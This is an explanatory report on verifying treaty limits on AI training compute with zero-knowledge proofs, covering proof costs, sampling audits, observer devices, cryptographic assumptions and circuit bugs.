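A proof of every training step would connect the weights, data and code, and could count the operations. It would also have to show that training began from random weights generated in an agreed way. Otherwise the state could start with a model it had already trained in secret and declare only the last part of the training. Even then, the proof would cover only the work needed to produce this model, not failed experiments or other jobs on the same chips.

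A proof of the total is much simpler, because it only has to cover adding up the log. Like the enclave's verdict, it would hide the total. If the total were over the limit, the inspected state could not produce a valid proof, so the treaty would have to treat a missing proof the same way as a missing enclave report.

This proof answers the question only if the log is true, which the mathematics cannot establish. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enter and leave a cluster so that inspectors have raw evidence of how the inspected state used its machines, which they need before they can check whether the declared work was correct or permitted. If an observer device that both states trust recorded the run and signed the log's root, the inspected state could not invent a log, and the proof would only have to show that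 the total was within the limit.

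## What do proofs cost, and can they reach frontier training?

A proof that the declared training produced the declared weights has to cover the training arithmetic. The inspected state bears most of the expense because it has to produce the proof.

### What researchers have measured

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected published proving times and re-ran several systems on their own machines. The table combines their figures with one for ZKML from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) and one for Kaizen from Liang and colleagues. Neither of those two sources names the hardware. The A100 is an Nvidia accelerator from 2020, one generation older than the H100.

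| System | Date | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 2024 (history) | 81 million | – | about an hour per run of the model | all training |
| zkLLM | 2024 (history) | 13 billion | one A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | all training |
| Kaizen | 2024 (history) | 10 million | – | 882 s per training step | language models (it proved an image model) |
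| VeriLoRA | 2025 | 3–13 billion | one A100 | 122–249 s per fine-tuning step | changes to the model's main weights |
| zkLLMPoT | October 2026 | 13 billion | one A100 | 131 s for 512 tokens | all training, some operations, the commitment to the weights |
| zkLLM, re-run | November 2026 | 7 billion | one A100 | 48 s for 2,048 tokens | all training, the commitment to the weights |
| VeriLoRA, re-run | November 2026 | 13 billion | one A100 | 327 s per fine-tuning step | changes to the model's main weights |
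| Attestable (company's claim) | 2026 | 31 billion | one H100 | 0.019 s per token | all training; no outside review |

None of these systems has proved a step of pre-training, the long first phase that produces a language model's weights. VeriLoRA comes closest in size, but it covers a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. Kaizen proves whole training steps, but for a model about 1,300 times smaller than one with 13 billion parameters. At 882 seconds per step, proving 100,000 steps of that small model one after another would take 2.8 years.

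Committing to the weights can take longer than proving. Liang and colleagues found that commitment takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so a 13-billion-parameter model would need about half an hour on top of the 131 seconds of proving. The inspected state commits once per model and can reuse the commitment in later checks.

Comparisons between systems are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. The original zkLLM took 803 seconds and the re-run took 48. The re-run used a model about half the size, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The rest must come from differences in the code or in what each team timed. Balan and colleagues report that zkDL, another system for training proofs, takes under a second per update for a network as large as Kaizen's.

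### Why proving is slow

Accelerators get their speed from 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs use numbers that are 31 to about 256 bits long. A 256-bit multiplication takes many smaller ones, which most provers run on the chip's integer circuits, leaving its much faster matrix circuits idle.

The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of accelerator memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover handles one layer at a time. Proving a step with 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens needed 45 gigabytes at once, too much for a 40-gigabyte card.

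Specialized chips could speed up parts of the work, but proving time is spread over several kinds of operation. In the VeriLoRA tests, lookups took between 27% and 39% of the time. A chip that did them instantly would cut a 327-second proof to 200 seconds at best. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty accelerator designs for proofs and found that only three had been tested on a machine-learning model, and none on a language model.

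### The factor of 500,000

In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that proofs need about 500,000 times as much computation as the work they check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote this as the overhead for training, but the calculation is for inference. Baker and colleagues treated zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time needed to prove one token, then multiplied it by the same chip's ordinary speed of 668 tokens per second to get about 536,000.

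But zkLLM's 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens. Counting that pass as one token makes sense when a model is writing an answer and the prover makes a separate proof for each new token, because each one needs another pass through the model. In training, the model processes all the tokens of a text in one pass, so the proof takes 0.39 seconds per token, about 260 times the ordinary figure.

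VeriLoRA is a better guide because it includes the backward pass (backpropagation), which computes how each weight should change. Its proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step. At that rate, the example cluster would need about 274 years to prove its 100-day run, so a complete proof is still impractical with the corrected estimate.

### Proving a sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only randomly chosen pieces of the run. They work out their costs for Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion parameters, whose training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a little over a third of the example treaty's limit. Checking every multiplication in one training step would take about 5.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> equations. Checking samples from every part of the step takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Under a treaty, the protocol would run as follows:

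1. The inspected state writes a specification of one training step. This lists the layers and their sizes, the number formats, the order in which chips combine results and the way the data are divided into batches.
2. It publishes a single hash that covers the specification, the Merkle root of the data and the Merkle root of the starting weights. It also commits to a limit on the total number of operations.
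3. The verifying state picks random items from the committed data. The inspected state runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the genesis proof.
4. During training, the accelerators hash six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step. The inspected state publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, in which each link fixes all the earlier ones.
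5. An observer device on the cables between servers hashes the data that pass, so that the state cannot invent the run.
6. The verifying state signs the end of the chain and then reveals a random number that it committed to before training began. This number decides which steps, layers and entries it will check.
7. The inspected state re-runs the chosen steps on its own chips and gives the results to a zkVM as private inputs. The program inside confirms that each number belongs to a published root, recomputes the chosen entries and compares the traffic with the device's record. The resulting proof is about 200 kilobytes.

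The genesis proof does not show that the committed starting weights were random. The state also has to keep old weights for the re-runs. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, so 100 consecutive copies take 81 terabytes, which a large cluster can easily store. To check an older step, the state has to replay the training from a saved copy and get exactly the same numbers.

### Why the arithmetic has to be repeatable

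Accelerators train with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The order of addition can therefore change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

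An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in whatever order its threads finish, so two runs of the same training step usually differ slightly. Even a difference in the last digit changes the hash completely. An honest state that re-ran a challenged step would then fail to reproduce its published roots and appear to have cheated.

The remedy is to fix the order of every addition, which slows the chips down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown while training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. It was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of it came from the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Frontier training has been made repeatable before. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's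 own chips.

Rounding also rules out Freivalds' check, a shortcut that tests a matrix product with random numbers. The check computes the same quantity in two ways, and with floating-point numbers the results can differ even when the product is right. The protocol instead recomputes single entries. The zkVM has a special circuit that splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, then checks the multiplication, addition and rounding as operations on whole numbers. This takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

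Earlier systems avoid the problem by first converting the model to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places and can be treated as integers in a proof. The proof then covers a computation that the chips never ran. This approximation may be good enough for a single answer from a finished model, but in training the differences carry over from one step to the next. Suppose a weight is 0.50, each training step adds 0.004, and the fixed-point copy keeps two decimal places. The copy rounds 0.504 back to 0.50 every time, so after 100 steps the real weight is 0.90 and the copy is still 0.50. Real systems keep many more digits, but the final weights would still differ from the real model's. Their hashes would not match, so the proof could not show how the real model was trained.

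### What random checks catch

Suppose a fraction *f* of the entries in a published array are false, and the verifying state picks *k* entries independently at random. The cheating goes unnoticed if all the picked entries are true, which has probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. To keep this probability at or below a target *t*, *k* has to be at least ln(1/*t*) / −ln(1 − *f*), which is close to ln(1/*t*) / *f* when *f* is small.

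Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues choose *f* = 1% and *t* = 10<sup>−20</sup>. The natural logarithm of 10<sup>20</sup> is 46.05, and dividing by 0.01 gives 4,605 checks. With *f* = 1%, 4,605 checks all miss with probability 0.99<sup>4,605</sup>, or about 10<sup>−20</sup>. The protection weakens quickly for smaller amounts of cheating:

| Share of false entries | Chance that 4,605 checks all miss | Checks needed for 10<sup>−20</sup> |
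|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 10<sup>−200</sup> | 437 |
| 1% | about 10<sup>−20</sup> | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 46,052 |
| 0.01% | 63% | about 460,000 |
| 0.001% | 95% | about 4.6 million |

Under a limit on operations, a cheater gains little from falsifying such small shares. Each entry in a matrix product takes a fixed amount of work, so falsifying 0.01% of the entries would let a state misreport only about 0.01% of the operations, or 10<sup>22</sup> out of 10<sup>26</sup>. Other rules are more exposed because a false entry feeds into every later layer, and those layers pass their checks as long as they process the false input correctly. A state might alter a few numbers to steer a model in a direction that the declared data would not. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not established how small a useful deviation can be, and they say that security below 1% is not a proven result.

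A state could instead understate how much training it did, but a few checks would usually expose this. If it trained on twice the declared data, only half of its steps would use data from the committed set. The chance that seven randomly chosen steps all pass is 1 in 128, so seven checks would detect the cheating more than 99% of the time. Detecting an extra 10% of data with the same confidence would take 49 checks. The observer device's count of exchanges between servers would reveal extra training steps, and a wider model would not match the shapes in the committed weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

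Those checks would miss a model that the state had trained elsewhere. Suppose it trained a stronger model on an undeclared cluster, far over the limit, and copied those weights into the declared run at one of its 100,000 steps. Nearly every weight in that update would be false, but only a check of that step could reveal it. The general audit in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate has 10,610 challenges, so the chance that any of them falls on that step is about 10%. Even then, the audit could miss the substitution, because most challenges test a single operation, which may not be the update. One remedy would be to open a few weights at every step. A normal update moves each weight only slightly, so a sudden replacement would stand out. The state would then have to spread the substitution over many steps, and a random challenge would be more likely to land on one of them.

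### Keeping the architecture secret

Most proofs hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture. The verifying state needs the equations to check the proof, and because designers write them for one architecture, the state can work out the number and size of the layers. zkLLMPoT, for example, treats the architecture as public. Baker and colleagues object to this as well as to the cost. Balan and colleagues add that proofs of training normally expose the training procedure too, which is often a trade secret.

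Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues get around this by making the design part of the private input. The equations describe a general checking program, which reads the secret specification and tests the operations it lists. The same public program works for both a small prototype and a frontier model, and the verifying state sees only the specification's hash.

Some information still gets out. The length of the published chain reveals the number of layers, and the storage the run needs suggests the model's size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this because developers already disclose such facts to regulators, but under a treaty a rival government would learn them. Their protocol also keeps a public running count of operations, which would show the verifying state exactly how much computing each step and the whole run took. A treaty version would have to hide this count, as the proof of the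 log's total does.

### How much of the budget rests on measurement

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the protocol would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a deployable proof of concept could exist within about 36 months, which means by mid-2029. They expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years. The main part of the 2–10% comes from a real experiment on a much smaller model:

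| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic, 7 billion parameters, one server | 1.6–8.2% | measured |
| Repeatable arithmetic, 405 billion parameters, thousands of chips | 1.6–8.2% | assumed to be the same |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | estimated for improved code; a first version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Equations per multiplication and addition | 90 | estimated, with a range of 50–150 |
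| Proving speed | a million equations per second per accelerator | assumed |
| Proof of one full training step | 7 hours on 1,024 accelerators, about $14,000 | calculated from the estimates above |
| All challenges in a run of 100,000 steps | about $326,000 | calculated from the estimates above |

The total is low because the audit proves only ten steps in full, and most of the other challenges test one operation each. Proving all 100,000 steps, even with sampling inside each one, would cost about $1.4 billion, or fourteen times the training budget.

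The measured slowdown may not carry over to a larger cluster. The experiment divided the work in one of the ways that developers use, but frontier runs usually also split each layer across the chips in a server, so the chips must add up their partial results at every layer. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested this kind of exchange, the repeatable versions lost 64% to 89% of the bandwidth on large messages. They calculate that this could add 6% to 10% to each step's time. They expect the real loss to be smaller and think it could be removed with custom code, which they have not yet written.

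The simple proof that a log's total stays within the limit would take far less computation. If each entry needed 1,000 equations, one accelerator working at the assumed speed could prove this for a million-entry log in about 17 minutes.

### What the protocol does not yet cover

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and consider the proof of backpropagation the riskiest. A fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a language model of even a million parameters using the floating-point arithmetic that chips perform. Kaizen handled a larger image model, but with the integer arithmetic of ordinary proofs.

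The protocol also covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models have a mixture-of-experts design, including DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). In these models, a small internal network routes each token to certain experts, so the specification cannot list the operations in advance. The state would have to commit to these routing choices at every step and prove them too.

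The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The model generates the training data during the run, so the state cannot commit to them beforehand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics problems and code with tests. Until someone extends the protocol, a state could stay within a limit on pre-training and still do unlimited reinforcement learning that the proof does not cover.

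The observer device sits between servers, so it cannot see the traffic between chips within a server. It would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second on each link, and no openly designed, formally verified device does that yet. The software that moves data between Nvidia chips has no stable public format, so matching the recorded traffic to the arrays in the commitments would require modifying that software or getting Nvidia's help. Runs that span several data centres would need devices on links that different parties control.

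Hardware faults could also look like cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting it, in a run of ten million accelerator-hours. Baker and colleagues are less worried, citing studies that found at most 30 memory faults per billion device-hours. That rate would mean less than one in such a run, but the studies did not count errors in the computing circuits. If the higher estimate is right, and each error falls in a different step, 10 to 100 of the 10,000 single-operation challenges would land on an affected step. An honest state might then be unable to reproduce what it had committed to. If the treaty excused such failures, a cheating state could blame false entries on faulty chips.

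## What must still be trusted when a proof is called trustless?

Whoever checks a zero-knowledge proof doesn't have to trust the chips that computed it. Developers often call these proofs trustless, meaning that they require trust only in mathematics, but a treaty proof also depends on where the records came from, numbers that somebody chose in advance, unproven conjectures, and the computers at both ends.

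### Records that match nothing real

A proof that the log's total is within the limit would be just as valid if an official had typed the log by hand.

Proving the training arithmetic as well means a false record takes more computation to produce, because the state has to carry out the calculations it claims. But the state could still lie about where and when it did them. In the example, it could train a modest model on 1,000 of its 10,000 accelerators, commit honestly to every step, and declare that the whole cluster had done this work slowly. In 200 days the other 9,000 accelerators could perform up to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a different model, well over the limit.

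Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer who produces all the commitments can describe "phantom computations" that fit together perfectly. Their protocol therefore needs the observer device between servers. In this case, the device would record traffic among the 9,000 accelerators beyond what the declared run explained.

The device cannot monitor traffic inside a server, where eight accelerators could perform up to 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 200 days, about half of what it took to train GPT-3. The state would still have to bring data in and take the finished model out, so inspectors would need to watch those links too.

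### Who owns the observer device?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the verifying state installs its own device to copy and hash the traffic. In the other, the network cards already in the servers hash the traffic and sign the results with built-in keys, as an enclave does. The second version needs no new equipment in the cables, but the verifying state again has to trust a manufacturer's keys and firmware, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

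| | Device owned by the verifying state | Attested network card |
|---|---|---|
| What its record depends on | guarding the device and its cables | the manufacturer's keys and firmware |
| How the inspected state could cheat | run a cable around it, or tamper with it | extract a key, or alter the firmware |
| How the verifying state could spy | hide a transmitter or a coded signal in it | get the manufacturer to add a hidden channel |
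| Main technical obstacle | hashing 400 gigabits per second in an open design | hashing speed |

Nvidia's BlueField-3 card can hash about 10 gigabytes per second, but a 400-gigabit link carries up to 50. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use attested cards only for early adopters. They think any regime meant to hold against well-resourced opponents needs the verifying state's own devices.

The inspected state then has a rival's electronics reading its traffic. Cankaya proposes that the device send out only hashes, and that an optical splitter copy this output to the inspected state. Because the inspected state has the same traffic, it can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else left the device. The device would not send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Each state would record the arrival times itself.

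A malicious device could still hide information in the timing or colour of its light. Cankaya therefore proposes that the inspected state receive the signal, convert it to electricity and resend it as new light. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifying state's device, which checks that the inspected state has not changed the data. Each side then needs to trust only its own electronics. The parts they share are optical, and the simplest splitter is a pair of fused glass fibres that inspectors can examine under a microscope.

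The verifying state could also guess predictable traffic and check its guesses against the hashes, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mix a secret key into the hashes. But the verifying state would then have to install a device containing a key it does not know, and their analysis does not cover a device that is compromised or colludes with the inspected state.

### The secret left over from setup

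Some proof systems require someone to generate public parameters from a secret number before anyone can use them. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) calls this step a trusted setup. Anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. A system whose parameters depend on no such secret has a transparent setup.

For example, suppose the secret number is 6 and a log has two entries, 9 and 14. The formula 9 + 5*x* gives the first entry at *x* = 0 and the second at *x* = 1. In a pairing-based system, the commitment is a disguised form of the formula's value at the secret number, here 39. The public parameters contain disguised powers of the secret, so the inspected state can compute the commitment without knowing the secret.

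If the state knew that the secret was 6, it could find another formula that also gives 39 at *x* = 6, such as 3 + 6*x*. Its entries would be 3 and 9. The state could commit to the true log, which totals 23, and later prove that the total was 12. Without the secret, it would have no practical way to find such a formula.

Rival states can create the parameters together so that neither learns the secret. Each state hides a secret number by raising a fixed number to that power and keeping only the remainder after division by another fixed number. Suppose the fixed number is 2 and the divisor is 23. State A picks 3 and publishes 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. State B picks 5 and raises 8 to that power, which gives 32,768, and publishes the remainder, 16. Since 32,768 is 2<sup>15</sup>, the combined secret is 15. Neither state can work this out without the other's secret number. With numbers this small, either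 could find the other's by trial, but real ones have about 77 digits. Each state does the same for every power in the parameters and proves that it built on the previous state's numbers.

Cryptographers call this procedure a ceremony. Any number of participants can join, and the secret is safe if just one of them destroys its number. The cryptocurrency Zcash used six participants in 2016, and Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 drew more than 140,000 contributions. Two governments would need far fewer participants, because each has to trust only itself. If the verifying state takes part and destroys its number, the inspected state cannot forge a proof even if it has bribed everyone else.

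The verifying state could also generate the parameters alone, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (Sheybani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) mentions. It could then forge proofs, but it would gain nothing by forging evidence that its rival had complied. The inspected state would bear the risk instead, because badly formed parameters could make its proofs leak private information. Georg Fuchsbauer showed in 2018 that, under a plausible assumption, the inspected state can rule this out for several leading systems by testing the parameters first. Other governments could not rely on the proofs, however, because the verifying state might have forged them.

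Systems differ in how often they need a ceremony:

| System | Setup | What must stay hard |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16 (pairing-based) | a ceremony for every circuit | problems on elliptic curves with pairings |
| PLONK with pairing-based commitments | one ceremony for all circuits up to a chosen size | problems on elliptic curves with pairings |
| STARKs (hash-based) | public random numbers, no secret | finding two inputs with the same hash |
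| Designated-verifier proofs | no ceremony | decoding messages that contain random errors |

The first three rows follow the classification in *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026). With Groth16, every change to the treaty's checking circuit would require another ceremony. PLONK avoids this. Sheybani and colleagues say its proofs are normally two to five times as large, but the difference hardly matters when both are small enough to email.

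Developers sometimes wrap a STARK inside a Groth16 proof to get a smaller proof, even though STARKs alone look like the natural choice for rivals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for such an outer layer. A treaty that accepted wrapped proofs would again depend on the setup ceremony and on the assumptions about elliptic curves.

### Problems that nobody has proved hard

Cryptographers believe the problems in the last column of the table are hard because decades of public effort have not produced a fast solution, but nobody has proved that they are. A state's own cryptanalysts may have found faster methods and have good reason not to publish them.

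Published estimates of how hard a system is to break can also fall suddenly. Many early pairing-based systems used an elliptic curve called BN254, whose designers expected an attack to take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster method of attack for the kind of field BN254 uses, and later estimates fell to between 2<sup>100</sup> and 2<sup>110</sup> steps. That is still far more than any known computer could carry out, but it is at least 250,000 times fewer than the designers expected, and Zcash moved to a larger curve.

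Hash-based proofs depend on fewer assumptions. *PAC to the Future* (2026) says that they rely cryptographically only on a collision-resistant hash function, one for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. In practice, designers have often also relied on a conjecture from coding theory to decide how many random points the verifier must test. In November 2025, several papers disproved the most optimistic form of that conjecture. This did not produce a working attack, but designs that relied on that form would need more tests for the same guarantee.

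The verifying state bears most of this risk. Groth16 proofs made with sound parameters hide the private input even from someone with unlimited computing power, so a cryptanalytic breakthrough would let the inspected state forge verdicts but would not expose its log.

When an audit checks only a sample of training steps, these risks are small compared with the risk that the sample misses the false ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if 1% of steps are false and the verifying state checks 1,000 steps, it will miss every false one about once in 23,000 audits. They therefore describe their protocol as good enough for detection and do not claim a full 2<sup>−128</sup> guarantee.

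### Hash functions built for speed

SHA-256 is normally fast because it uses simple operations on bits, which chips do well, but a proof has to express each of those operations as equations in a finite field. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 7,500 equations for one SHA-256 step and 75 for the same step of Poseidon, a newer hash function that uses the field's own addition and multiplication.

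The observer device hashes with SHA-256 because it has to keep up with the data on the cables. The accelerators commit to their results with Poseidon because the proof has to check thousands of those commitments, and using SHA-256 for them would make this part of the proof take about a hundred times as much computation.

Poseidon, introduced in 2019, has had much less scrutiny than SHA-256, which cryptanalysts have studied since 2001. Its simple algebra reduces the computation needed for proofs, but also lets attackers try to break it by solving equations. In 2024 researchers published attacks showing that some full-strength versions of two related designs, Griffin and Arion, are less secure than claimed. The best-known attacks on Poseidon through 2025, several of which won prizes from the Ethereum Foundation, broke versions with fewer rounds of mixing than the standard ones.

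If Poseidon failed, the inspected state could find two sets of numbers with the same root, publish the root, and choose which set to prove things about after learning the challenge. As a precaution, the proof system could use more Poseidon rounds, which would predictably increase the computation needed for the proof. The state could also publish a SHA-256 root of its most important records alongside the Poseidon root. This helps only if the proof also covers the SHA-256 root, so it would be practical for the log and the final weights but not for every array at every step.

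### The imaginary hash function behind Fiat-Shamir

When the prover computes its own challenges by hashing, as in the Fiat-Shamir method, the security argument must assume more about the hash than collision resistance. Cryptographers usually treat the hash as a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a fresh random number for every new input. No real hash function is a random oracle, because each is a short public program that anyone can run. Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls such idealised models bogus and warns that they can give people confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in the real world.

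Theorists had long known of artificial schemes with this flaw. In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found it in a type of proof system used in practice, which works backwards through a computation with sumcheck. Their attack works for any hash function. They put a copy of the hash inside the program whose output the prover must prove, so that the program can calculate the challenge before the verifier's check.

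The earlier sumcheck example shows why this is fatal. To claim a total of 33 instead of 38, the inspected state had to send the false expression 18 − 3*x* in place of 23 − 8*x*. Both equal 15 when *x* = 1. A program that knows the challenge in advance can choose false values that match the true ones at that point.

Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any program, they could build another that always gives the same results but allows false proofs, so testing the program would not reveal the trick. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the paper exciting in theory but does not expect practical attacks to follow, because the circumstances are still highly contrived.

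A treaty comes closer to those circumstances than most uses do, because the party with a motive to cheat may help write the checking program. The verifying state should therefore write or rebuild the program itself from an agreed description, and reject any version that contains unexplained hashing. The surest defence is for the verifying state to send live random challenges, which makes Fiat-Shamir unnecessary. However, other governments could not then check the proof later, because the two states could have staged the exchange.

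### Where standard numbers come from

Cryptographic standards contain constants, such as the coefficients of a curve or the numbers that a hash function mixes in. Whoever chooses these constants may know something about them that nobody else does.

This probably happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST published in 2006 with two unexplained constants from the National Security Agency (NSA). The generator keeps a secret internal number, which it combines with one constant to produce each output and with the other to produce the next internal number. In a small version modulo 23 with constants 5 and 10, if the internal number is 7, the output is 5<sup>7</sup>, or 17, and the next internal number is 10<sup>7</sup>, or 14.

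The designer chose 10 because it is 5<sup>3</sup> modulo 23. Anyone who knows this can cube the output, 17, which also gives 14 modulo 23, and then predict everything the generator will produce. The real standard used points on an elliptic curve, where others cannot recover the hidden relationship. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that such a relationship could exist. NIST withdrew its support in 2013, after journalists reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted the weakness.

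An intruder can also take over someone else's back door. In December 2015 the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers concluded that an intruder had replaced the constant in Juniper's version of the generator with one that would let the intruder decrypt traffic.

Treaty negotiators can reduce the risk by insisting on constants that leave the designer little choice. SHA-256, for instance, takes its constants from the square and cube roots of the first prime numbers, which anyone can recompute. A designer can still try many natural-looking recipes and keep the one that gives a convenient result, as Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed for elliptic curves in 2014. Two rival states could do better by each committing to a random number, then revealing both numbers and hashing the pair to generate the constants. Neither state could steer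 the outcome without knowing the other's number in advance.

### Rival national standards

Governments mostly trust their own cryptography. The NSA designed the hash function SHA-256, while China has its own, SM3, and Russia has Streebog. In 2019 the cryptographer Léo Perrin found a hidden structure in a table of constants in Streebog that its designers had presented as random. He did not find a way to exploit it, but nobody outside the design team could say why it was there. Suspicion can lead even allies to reject a standard. In 2018 delegates to the International Organization for Standardization rejected two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel objected.

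The two states can use both SHA-256 and SM3 for commitments instead of choosing one. If the inspected state publishes a root of the same log under each function, it can change the log later only by finding a substitute that matches both roots, so the verifying state is protected as long as either function remains secure. The inspected state has to mix secret random data into both hashes, because a weakness in either could expose something about the log.

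The verifying state could apply the same reasoning to whole proofs and demand two, from systems with different assumptions, so that a cheat would have to break both. The inspected state would then have to produce both proofs and risk a leak from either.

The compromise takes a lot of computation inside a proof. SM3 works on bits much as SHA-256 does, so it would presumably also need around a hundred times as many equations as Poseidon. Poseidon was designed by academic researchers rather than a national agency, which may help it politically. But US federal agencies generally have to protect sensitive information with NIST-approved algorithms, and officials on either side might hesitate to rest a treaty on a function their own government has not endorsed.

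### The machines at each end

The inspected state's proving computers hold the log, the weights or both, which the proof is meant to keep secret. Spyware on these computers could leak those secrets even if the computers have no network connection and only the proof leaves the room.

A proof contains many random numbers, which hide the private input, and malicious software could choose those numbers to encode a message. A 200-kilobyte proof is far too small to hold a model's weights, but it could hold a description of the architecture. The state could compute each proof on two machines with independently written software and the same random seed, and release it only if the two results matched.

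The inspected state also has to limit how the verifying state uses the protocol. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim secrecy for proofs made one after another within an audit, but not for audits that run at the same time. Until someone extends the analysis to simultaneous audits, a treaty should forbid overlapping audits.

The verifying state has to trust the computer that checks the proof. Checking takes milliseconds, so the state can compile its own copy of the checker and run it on several unrelated machines. It also has to trust that the published parameters are the ones from the ceremony, which it can confirm by comparing hashes. It is harder to confirm that the agreed equations express the treaty rule.

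The random challenges need the most care. If the inspected state learned in advance the secret number that decides which steps the audit will check, it could confine its cheating to the other steps, and every proof would pass. A generator with a back door like Dual_EC_DRBG's would allow this without any break-in, provided the inspected state knew the hidden relationship between its constants and had seen some earlier output. The verifying state can protect itself by adding together, modulo a fixed number, the results from several independent sources, such as two hardware generators from different makers and a sequence of dice rolls. The sum stays unpredictable as long as one source does.

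## What happens if the checking code is wrong?

An enclave signs the output of whatever program it loaded, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the inspected state's data satisfied the equations the two states agreed on. If the program or the equations are wrong, the signature or proof is still valid but certifies the wrong thing.

Suppose the program that adds up the training log keeps its total in a 64-bit integer, the usual size on modern processors. The total would go back to 0 after reaching about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. It could never reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, so the program would return "within the limit" for every log. An enclave would sign that result and a zkVM would prove it, since both would have run the program exactly as written.

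One test with an oversized log would expose this mistake. Mistakes in a circuit can survive any number of such tests.

### The equation that nobody wrote

A circuit cannot divide whole numbers directly. Instead, the prover supplies the quotient and the remainder, and the circuit checks them by multiplying.

Suppose a treaty limits average use to 10 units per chip, and a log shows that 8 chips did 90 units of work. Dividing gives 11 with a remainder of 2, so the state has broken the rule. The circuit contains the equation

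8 × quotient + remainder = 90

The true average, 11, and remainder, 2, satisfy the equation because 8 × 11 + 2 = 90. But 8 × 10 + 10 is also 90, so the state can claim an average of 10 with a remainder of 10 and pass. The circuit's designer forgot to require that the remainder be smaller than 8. The designer can add this constraint with the same binary-digit test that kept the log's total within its limit, by making the state write 7 minus the remainder as three binary digits. A remainder of 10 would give −3, which is 94 modulo 97 and too large for three binary digits.

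The check also accepts a quotient of 23 with a remainder of 3, because these give 187, which equals 90 modulo 97. A state could use this to exaggerate its declared work and hide chip-hours spent on something else. Requiring the quotient to be at most 11 prevents this, because the left side can then reach only 95, which is less than 97.

Ordinary tests miss such errors because a circuit's code both calculates the quotient and remainder and writes the equations they must satisfy. Honest software always calculates 11 and 2, so the proof passes whether or not the extra equations exist. The security firm zkSecurity (2026) calls a missing link of this kind "invisible on the happy path". A cheating state can replace the code that does the calculation, which runs on its own machine, and then only the equations constrain the values it uses.

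### How common the problem is

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024 in systems that use SNARKs, a broad family of short proofs that need no live exchange. Of the 107 security audits they read, 75 had found serious flaws specific to the proofs. Circuits accounted for 99 of the 141 vulnerabilities, and 95 of those came from missing constraints:

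| Cause of the missing constraint | Number |
|---|---|
| The designer translated the intended rule into equations wrongly | 32 |
| Nothing constrained the circuit's inputs | 25 |
| The code calculated a value but never constrained it | 14 |
| A designer reused a circuit outside the conditions it was written for | 9 |
| Numbers wrapped around the prime | 8 |
| Other | 7 |

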